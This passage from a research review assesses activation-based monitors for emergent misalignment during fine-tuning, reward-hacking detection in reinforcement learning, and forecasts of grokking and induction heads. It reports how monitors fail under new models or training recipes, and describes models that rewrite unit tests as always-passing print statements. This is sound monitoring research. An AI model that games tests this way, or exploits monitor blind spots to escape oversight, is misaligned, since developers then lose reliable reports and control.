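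These results are impressive for a test on new data, but the false-alarm rate is less reassuring when counted by run. All 12 runs that stayed safe used the number sequences, which were designed to cause misalignment but failed to do so in these models. The alarm never went off in these runs, but their activations hardly moved, so they were easy to classify. Even if the 12 runs were independent, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 22 per cent.

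### The alarm mostly coincides with the change

The misalignment rate passed 6 per cent in 24 runs. The alarm went off before the checkpoint where this happened in 4 runs, at that checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4. The median lead was zero steps and the mean was 0.4. The alarm came at most 20 steps early and at most 10 steps late, in runs of roughly 120 steps. Nghiem and colleagues recommend the monitor for screening checkpoints and do not present it as a consistent advance warning.

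From the errors for each model and dataset, we can infer that three of the four early alarms came from the three LLaMA runs on financial advice, and the fourth from a Qwen run on the same data. Three of the four late alarms came from the three Gemma runs on subtly wrong advice. If the forest slightly overestimates the rate for one combination of model and data, its estimate will cross 6 per cent early in every seed, and if it underestimates the rate, its estimate will cross late. The early alarms may therefore be due to calibration errors rather than to activations changing before the rate did.

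The timing of the event is also uncertain. If all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint counts as dangerous when at least five are bad. A model with a true rate of 10 per cent would give four or fewer bad answers about 14 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 3 per cent would give five or more about 7 per cent of the time. Chance could easily shift the measured timing by one checkpoint, which is as large as most of the leads and lags.

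The method was unlikely to warn of misalignment far in advance. The researchers trained the forest to estimate the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, so a successful alarm coincides with the crossing. Their scoring also counts early warnings as false positives. An alarm that went off two checkpoints early in all 24 runs would add 48 false positives, or 19 per cent of the safe checkpoints. All five actual false positives came shortly before a crossing. To better test whether activations can forecast misalignment, researchers could train the forest to predict the rate 20 or 30 steps later, then count an alarm as correct if the crossing follows within a fixed window.

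### Drift without labelled directions

The trait directions depend on labels, because someone has to choose the traits and write instructions for and against each one. Nghiem and colleagues also tested measures that need no such choices. The table shows some of these alternatives to the seven traits, each with whichever regression method missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

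| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Drift along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Drift along seven principal components | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Size of the drift, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
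| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

A persona vector, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, is also a labelled direction. It is the difference between the average activations of responses that show a trait and of responses that don't. The principal components are the directions in which the average activation moved most during the calibration runs, so finding them requires no labels. Seven random directions missed 43.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, and seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9 per cent, so seven numbers were not enough on their own. In a separate test, honesty alone missed only 2.8 per cent.

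The miss rates understate how well the undirected measures work. Drift size ranks a dangerous checkpoint above a safe one about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the seven traits, so a poorly placed alarm level could explain much of the gap in miss rates. But every monitor in the table used runs with measured misalignment rates to set its alarm, so even the undirected ones relied on labels at that stage.

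Detecting misalignment is harder when harmless training also moves the activations a long way. Nghiem and colleagues took prompts about extreme sports and paired each with a reckless answer and a safety-conscious one. They trained all four models on each version, with three seeds. The reckless answers produced average misalignment rates of 7.4 to 26.4 per cent, compared with at most 0.5 per cent for the safe ones. Yet in LLaMA, harmless training caused 72 per cent as much drift along the seven traits as harmful training did, and more than harmful training caused in any of the other three models. On these runs, the random forests still missed only 6.2 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged only 0.9 per cent of safe ones, because harmless and harmful training produced different patterns of drift across the traits.

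Simple measures gave more false alarms during longer harmless training. The models trained for 626 steps on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and misalignment stayed below 6 per cent. An alarm based only on the distance moved along the main axis of drift went off at about 69 per cent of checkpoints. Adding the step number and the distance per step reduced this to zero in three models and 2.8 per cent in Gemma. Monitors that use labelled directions can also fail when a run is much longer than those used for calibration. One version of the seven-trait monitor went off at 95 per cent of LLaMA's checkpoints, even with the step number added.

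None of the measures in the table describes the shape of the activation cloud. Nghiem and colleagues average the activations over the 115 prompts first, which keeps the cloud's position and discards its shape. Loops, dimension and rank describe only its shape, so they would miss a harmful shift that moved the activations for every prompt equally.

The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about shape. It suggests that an unlabelled measure can detect that fine-tuning has changed a model, but has trouble telling harmful changes from harmless ones. A shape measure would face the same problem, and Li and colleagues' finding that rank rises during ordinary instruction training gives little reason for optimism. The matched sports runs would be a good test, although measuring rank well would require more than 115 prompts.

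### Where the calibrated monitor fails

A calibrated monitor works best on runs that resemble those used to train it. Nghiem and colleagues got their main results with LoRA. When they updated all the weights instead, the same monitors missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. Drift along the main axis had levelled off by step 10, the first checkpoint after the start, so the checkpoints were too far apart to show whether activations or answers changed first.

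A monitor calibrated on some models may not work on others. One calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though recalibrating it on that model reduced the misses to 16.4 per cent. In Phi-4, which is about the same size, the monitor missed none without recalibration. Rewording the instructions that define the traits raised the miss rate on the original models from 1.8 to 8.8 per cent.

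The calibration data also had to contain enough dangerous examples. When the researchers removed all the harmful-advice datasets but kept the other data, including extreme sports, the monitors missed 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When they removed extreme sports too, the monitors missed 68 per cent. The calibration data then contained almost no examples of misalignment for three of the four models.

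The monitor never went off, at any threshold, on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. It measures drift from the start of the run, and these models may have had little further to drift. Recalibration did not solve the problem, because settings with few misses caused many false alarms. A developer who fine-tunes a model from an outside source would therefore need to test its behaviour first.

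At each checkpoint, the monitor needs only forward passes on 115 short prompts and a few small calculations, whereas the behavioural test needs 72 written answers and a judge. But calibrating the monitor for each model took 12 runs with 13 checkpoints each, and every checkpoint had to go through the behavioural test. That much testing would cover every checkpoint of 12 new runs of the same length, so the monitor saves work only for someone who fine-tunes the same model many times in similar ways.

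### Reward hacking during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce a different kind of unwanted behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. Its onset is easier to date than that of a broad change in values, because a program can often check whether the model cheated. Reward hacking may also be connected to emergent misalignment. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that after a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it became misaligned in other ways.

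Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, measured activations at every training step as reward hacking developed. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. The models earned reward when their code passed tests, but they could also rewrite the tests. Both models went through the same three phases in all five seeds. In the first 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests but still failed them. Between steps 10 and 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing them with print statements that always passed.

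To track this in the model's activations, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about taking or refusing a shortcut, none of them about programming. They took the average difference in activations between the two sides as a "shortcut" direction and measured how far each attempt's activations pointed along it. This score rose in runs where the model could rewrite the tests and stayed level in runs where it couldn't. It was higher for a cheating attempt than for an honest one 97 per cent of the time, whereas directions for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than chance at distinguishing the two. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked cheating less closely than the shortcut direction did.

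The score rose along with the rate of cheating, and Wu and Tang do not calculate a lead time, though their set-up would allow a good test of one. The score would warn of the return to cheating if it began rising between steps 10 and 25, while most attempts were still honest, but not if it rose only because more of the attempts were cheating. A researcher could distinguish these cases by plotting the score for honest attempts alone. The models also tried to cheat from the first step, so anyone reading their code would have seen the attempts before the cheating began to succeed.

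Wu and Tang also reduced the reward for attempts with a high shortcut score, which cut cheating in Phi-4-mini from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent. A developer who did this would have to be careful about using the same score as an alarm, because training would then favour low-scoring attempts, whether or not they are honest.

Other activation studies track changes within a single answer rather than over training. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, detect cheating while an already fine-tuned model is writing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) measures activations along a cheating-related direction as a model reasons, up to its first dishonest code edit. The highest value in a stretch of text predicted such edits better than the average did. A developer could use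 such a warning to stop an individual action, but not to predict that a model will begin cheating later in training.

The main direction of the weight changes also shifts more in runs with reward hacking. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this direction at steps 20 and 80. The average similarity was about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with reward hacking. But the reward in the hacking run had levelled off by about step 50, so the comparison spans the whole transition and can't show whether the shift in direction or the hacking came first.

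Any activation signal would also have to compete with forecasts based on behaviour. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict, before a training run starts, when at least half of the model's attempts will be cheating. Their simulator learns from earlier runs how correct answers, cheating and other attempts make one another more or less likely. They fitted it to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the results of eight new training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average, compared with 23.5 per cent when they ran each new set-up five times and used the median.

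The initial rate of cheating was a poor predictor of timing by itself, because some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the halfway point. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all affected the timing. *SimHack* predicts a range of onset times for a set-up without using measurements from the run in progress. Activations could be useful if they showed whether cheating would start earlier or later than forecast in a particular run.

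## Lead times and false alarms when signals are scored as forecasts

The test of *SimHack* was a real forecast, but few researchers have tested geometric signals this way. Hennick and Corlouer's loss-covariance signal, for example, has no published false-alarm rate. Nghiem and colleagues counted the false alarms of their misalignment monitor, but its median lead time was zero.

### What a fair test requires

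*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets the strictest rules. The event to be forecast is the first time a measure of behaviour crosses a fixed level. Howe had earlier set that level at half of each run's highest score, but dropped this definition after a late outlier distorted it. The alarm can go off only once per run and can use only the measurements made so far. The researcher chooses the signal and its alarm level on one set of runs, freezes both, and scores them once on fresh runs.

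Some of the runs must be negatives, in which the event never happens. If a negative run ended too soon, an alarm in it might have proved right with more training. In other negative runs, the network gets stuck on the wrong structure. A researcher can also make the ability impossible to learn, for example by removing everything from the training data that would reward it. These blocked runs give the clearest evidence about false alarms, because more training could not have made an alarm correct. Howe requires at least five negatives for setting an alarm and five more for testing it. Five is still few, since five runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 45 per cent.

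A signal should also improve on simpler ones. Weight norm, the overall size of the weights, takes almost no computation. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues used only the learning curve. They found that certain oscillations in the first few epochs forecast whether a network would grok much later. Some changes can even be predicted before training starts. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, a simple equation based on batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form. But such an equation gives the same prediction for every seed, so a signal from inside the network would add information if it could distinguish runs that differ only in their seed.

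### An alarm with a 50 per cent false-alarm rate

Wang and colleagues came close to this standard with modular addition, although their signal comes from a network's outputs instead of its activations. Every two steps, they recorded the log-probability that the network gave to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples, and summarized these values with 19 quantiles. For each 500-step window, they fitted a linear rule for how the quantiles change from one reading to the next. Their alarm goes off when the residual, the size of the rule's errors relative to the data, exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

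On fresh seeds, the alarm went off before test accuracy reached 99 per cent in four of the five runs that grokked (80 per cent), with a median lead of 1,068 steps. It also went off in six of the twelve runs that had not grokked by step 6,000 (50 per cent). With so few runs, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 142 to 2,426 steps for the median lead and 21 to 79 per cent for the false-alarm rate. In the fifth grokking run, the alarm went off after test accuracy had reached 99 per cent, and including that run lowers the median lead to 574 steps.

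Leaving out the late alarm, four of the ten alarms were right, or 40 per cent. This figure depends on how common the event is. If the alarm catches a share h of events, has a false-alarm rate f, and a share b of all runs contain an event, then

share of alarms that are right = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

In the test, a sudden change occurred in 5 of the 17 runs, so b was 29 per cent. If a developer monitored 1,000 runs and 2 per cent of them had a sudden change, the alarm would catch 16 of the 20 events and go off in 490 of the other 980 runs. Only 16 of the 506 alarms, about 3 per cent, would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.6 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low would take about 180 runs with no sudden change and no false alarms.

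An alarm that is usually wrong could still be useful if the only response were extra testing. In this example, the developer would test 506 runs instead of 1,000 and miss four events, which is a modest saving given that the monitor takes readings every two steps.

Raising the alarm threshold reduced false alarms but missed more grokking runs. With a threshold of five times the baseline in any single window, the alarm detected all five grokking runs but also went off in 11 of the 12 others. At twenty times the baseline, it detected two of the five and gave three false alarms. The original rule's performance also depended heavily on the seeds, and on another group of runs it detected none of the five that grokked.

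Some of the false alarms may have been correct but early. Wang and colleagues found that some networks without weight decay generalized only after 500,000 steps, far beyond the cut-off at step 6,000. There were twelve negative runs, the same number that four seeds at each of the three weakest weight-decay settings would produce. If the negative runs came from those settings, a developer could have distinguished them from the grokking runs by weight decay alone.

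In a pool of 22 runs, weight norm separated those that grokked from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.41 for the highest residual in each run. But weight norm did not help with timing. When the researchers set both alarms to the same target false-alarm rate on one group of runs and tested them on another, weight norm caught none of the four grokking runs. The residual caught three, with a median lead of about 274 steps.

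In the same study, halving the learning rate when the alarm went off didn't reliably bring on grokking sooner than halving it at a fixed or random step, and one run in ten failed to grok.

### Alarms that fail when the training recipe changes

Howe studied a much larger collection of 466 grokking runs, including transformers trained on modular arithmetic and MLPs trained on MNIST. Some runs had interventions, such as holding the weight norm fixed or pushing the representations towards a chosen structure. The interventions shifted the time of grokking by up to a factor of about 100 and broke the usual link between weight norm and generalization.

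Forecasting worked well on familiar kinds of run. On seeds that Howe had held back, an alarm that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60 per cent of the delay before grokking. It gave no false alarms in networks stuck on the wrong structure. On new runs, with the predictions registered in advance, the median warning was 18,000 steps.

Howe then set the alarms using only ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions. The weight-norm alarm's median lead fell to zero. The combined alarm also failed, because the interventions disturbed the signals that had prevented false alarms in negative runs. A simpler probe of the representation's content still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms in networks that seemed to be making progress but never generalized. An alarm tuned to avoid false alarms on past runs may therefore miss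 the event when the training recipe changes.

Knowledge of the mechanism improved the forecasts. Howe's earlier experiments had shown which weight norms allow grokking. When Howe ignored the content probe outside that range, it kept a lead of 12,400 steps under the interventions and missed nothing. Fitted alarm levels did not transfer between arithmetic and MNIST in either direction. In one set of arithmetic runs, no alarm could meet a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, because blocked networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before generalizing.

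The worst failure was a "label-free spectral probe" that had given a lead of 34,200 steps in an initial validation. Howe fixed the criteria for a second test in advance, and the probe gave false alarms in new networks that could not generalize. A check of individual runs showed that it had mostly been detecting the intervention. If nearly all the networks that grok have received an intervention and most of the others haven't, a probe that registers the intervention at step 500 will appear to predict grokking tens of thousands of steps ahead, even if it measures nothing related to generalization.

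Howe's paper never defines what this probe measured. "Spectral" suggests eigenvalues or singular values, but they could have come from activations, weights or gradients, so the failure isn't direct evidence against effective rank. It does show that testing on held-out runs is not enough when those runs share a confounding factor with the runs used to choose the signal.

### Forecasting induction heads from a known precursor

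Howe's best forecasts concern induction heads, which help a model continue repeated passages. Induction heads need each position to carry information about the token before it. An attention head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, supplies that information, so it should form before the induction heads do.

To test this, Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different seeds on an artificial language that contained repeated passages. The event to be forecast was when repetition improved the model's predictions by at least 2 nats in two consecutive measurements. Another 15 models served as negatives. Ten trained on the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer, which makes induction heads impossible. The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10.

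The alarm came before the event in all 30 runs, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of training, and it never went off in the 15 negatives. The models gained the ability in almost the same order as their alarms went off (rank correlation 0.977). The event came anywhere from step 5,650 to step 7,400, but the lead varied only from 825 to 1,125 steps. The alarm therefore narrowed down the timing considerably, unlike the early fall in participation ratio in Kazanskii's runs, where the lead varied as much as the grokking step.

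A threshold on the training loss, which Howe chose with hindsight to make it perform as well as possible, had the same rank correlation of 0.977. But its median lead was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. A rank correlation therefore means little without a lead time. Copying also improved slightly before the jump, but Howe found that the timing of this improvement was unrelated to the timing of the event (rank correlation −0.03), so a more sensitive behavioural test could not have replaced the internal signal in these models.

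Howe then fixed the forecast window at 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and tested it on two new set-ups. In wider models with less repetition in their data, all ten events fell inside the window. In models trained on a different artificial language, nine of ten did. Neither test produced a false alarm, though each had only three negatives.

In the original language, a previous-token head is useful only if passages repeat, so models trained on text without repetition had no reason to form one. Howe then tried to trigger false alarms with a trap language, in which the previous token also helps to predict the next one directly. Previous-token heads formed even in models that could not gain the copying ability, and the alarm went off falsely in all ten of these blocked runs.

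Howe had also registered a second version of the alarm, which went off only when the previous-token score and the early improvement in copying both passed their thresholds at the same measurement. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs where the ability emerged, it perfectly predicted the order in which they developed it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all tests, with the combined version used for the trap language, the alarm did not go off in 33 blocked runs. That is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9 per cent. If the rate were that high and only 2 per cent of runs contained an event, fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.

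The fixed interval also had limits. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and event. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event, about 84 per cent, and replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one:

1.11 × alarm step < event step < 1.36 × alarm step.

In a further blind test at a new learning rate, all five events fell inside this interval. But the interval is much less precise. An alarm at step 5,525 would give a range from about 6,130 to 7,510. That 1,380-step range is almost as wide as the spread of events in the original 30 runs, so the forecast loses much of its advantage over guessing from past runs.

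Public checkpoints support the claim that the previous-token head forms before the copying ability, but not that it precisely forecasts when the ability will appear. In five versions of Pythia, the head was already visible after 1.07 billion tokens, and the copying ability appeared by the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. An OLMo-2 checkpoint at 1 billion tokens also had the head without the ability. Because all five Pythia versions gained the ability between the same two checkpoints, they can't show whether models that form the head earlier also gain the ability earlier.

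The alarm also relies on knowing the circuit, because it measures the attention pattern of a particular kind of head. Howe did not score loops, dimension or rank on the induction runs. Repeating the experiment with these measures would be practical, because Howe used a single consumer graphics card and released the training and scoring code.

### Long leads without a false-alarm rate

Four other signals have changed before grokking in published experiments, but nobody has measured their false-alarm rates. Two come from gradients. Yongzhong Xu, in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tests whether the order of two training batches affects where the weights end up. Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, uses gradients to start simulated avalanches and measures how their size grows with the size of the network. The other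 two use activations and the correct answers. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measures how many hidden units have the same strongest frequency, and Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, compares the distances between classes with the distances within them.

| Signal | Lead over grokking | Runs that did not grok |
|---|---|---|
| Order of gradient steps (Xu) | 800 to 112,000 steps for translating commands; 200 to 65,000 for bracket matching; 600 to 1,600 for modular arithmetic | Six without weight decay, with no count of alarms |
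| Avalanche dimension (Wang) | 100 to 200 epochs | A mixed group of model widths, with no fixed alarm level |
| Shared frequency (Sivasankar) | Averages of 405 to 1,960 steps for multiplication | One of 180 |
| Class-distance ratio (Golwala) | Average of 950 steps over eight seeds | None |

Xu takes a copy of the network and makes one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B. A second copy takes the same steps in the opposite order. If g_A and g_B are the two gradients at the starting weights and η is the step size, the signal is

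distance between the two final sets of weights / (size of ηg_A × size of ηg_B).

This commutator defect is zero if the gradient is the same everywhere nearby, and large if the first step changes the gradient for the second. The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level.

The report of "no false positives" in six control runs means only that none of them grokked, and the alarm may still have gone off in some. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok, well past the alarm rule's tenfold threshold. It is unclear whether those networks also passed the rule's absolute threshold of 20.

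The alarm's timing was also a poor guide to when a network would grok. In three bracket-matching runs with the same settings, the alarm went off at step 200, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At a lower learning rate, the run whose alarm went off first, at step 1,000, grokked last, at step 44,000.

Xu emphasizes that the lead grows faster than the grokking time, roughly as the grokking time raised to the power 1.18 for command translation and 1.13 for bracket matching. An alarm with no information could produce almost the same result. If it always went off at step 1,000, and three networks grokked at steps 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the leads would be 1,000, 9,000 and 99,000 steps, and a power law fitted to them would have an exponent of about 1.17. The defect may still matter for grokking, since suppressing the associated part of the gradient delayed or prevented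 grokking on all three tasks. But that is evidence about causes and doesn't show that the start of the rise is a good forecast.

Wang's avalanche measure has a more basic problem, because no single run can produce it. The procedure links the network's parameters in a random graph. Any parameter with a gradient in the top 10 per cent passes part of it to its neighbours, which may push them over the same threshold. If the largest avalanche contains s updates and the network has N parameters, a fit across networks of different sizes gives the dimension D:

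s ∝ N^D.

In modular addition, D fell from about 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 afterwards, crossing the value of 1 that independent random gradients would produce. But the crossing appeared only when Wang aligned the runs by the epoch at which each had grokked, and not on the ordinary time axis. In the other task, learning the four cases of the XOR function, D crossed 1 in the opposite direction.

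The reported early warning comes from comparing networks at epoch 100, when D was about 1.02 in those that grokked and 1.75 in those that did not. But the networks that didn't grok came from a wider range of model sizes, so size could explain part of the difference. Models also grokked anywhere from epoch 29 to epoch 3,000, so in some networks the reading at epoch 100 may have come after grokking.

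Differences in training settings also complicate the evidence for synergy, the information that groups of hidden units carry jointly but not separately. Synergy can be measured without labels. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) found a small early peak in synergy in networks that later grokked, and lower synergy in networks that never did. They trained five seeds per setting and consider the result preliminary. The networks that never grokked had weight decay of 10 or 50, compared with 0.1 or 2 in those that did, and such strong weight decay could have lowered synergy by itself.

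The clearest reason not to treat a lead as a forecast comes from Sivasankar. An earlier version of the paper described shared frequencies as a cause and predictor of grokking, but the revised version withdraws both claims. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorized its training set first, and on every task memorization had a longer average lead than the shared frequencies did. Memorization would still be useless as an alarm, because all the runs on a given task memorized at the same checkpoint, regardless of when they grokked.

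The timing of the frequency signal was not much more informative. Its rank correlation with the grokking step was only 0.18. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between the signal and grokking varied more than the grokking step did, so a developer would have predicted grokking more accurately by guessing the average grokking step than by using the signal.

The signal also depends on knowing the structure of the task. To find frequencies in a network trained to multiply, Sivasankar ordered the answers as successive powers of one number, because multiplication forms a circle in that order. With modulus 97, the signal came before grokking in 17 of 20 runs. When the answers were in numerical order, the same activations gave a signal before grokking in only one run. Truong and colleagues note that their own frequency measure would need a different basis for a task that combines permutations. Persistent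 homology avoids this problem because the order of the answers doesn't affect a loop's persistence, but in Tang and colleagues' experiments the loop appeared no earlier than generalization.

Golwala's class-distance ratio did carry some information about timing. It is

average squared distance between class centres / average squared distance from a point to its own class centre,

calculated from the activations just before the output layer for up to 1,500 test examples. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication, the grokking step had a standard deviation of about 470 steps, while the lead's was 250. Weight norm changed an average of 450 steps after grokking in these runs.

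There are no negative runs, however, and the fixed baseline limits when the alarm can work. When trained on 40 per cent of the data, the network grokked at step 3,000, so the baseline made an early warning impossible. Golwala says the lead was missing because the delay between learning the structure and using it had disappeared. The longest lead, 14,800 steps on a single permutation run, was only 2,200 steps longer than the 12,600 that weight norm gave in the same run.

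Test accuracy is the most obvious alternative to the ratio, because both need labelled test examples. Golwala counts grokking from the point where test accuracy passes 95 per cent, but accuracy starts rising earlier. In five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 7, 32, 35, 37 and 99 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. An alarm set at 10 per cent accuracy might therefore have given nearly as much notice. It would also have needed less computation, since measuring the ratio once took 136 milliseconds, about 41 times as long as a training step.
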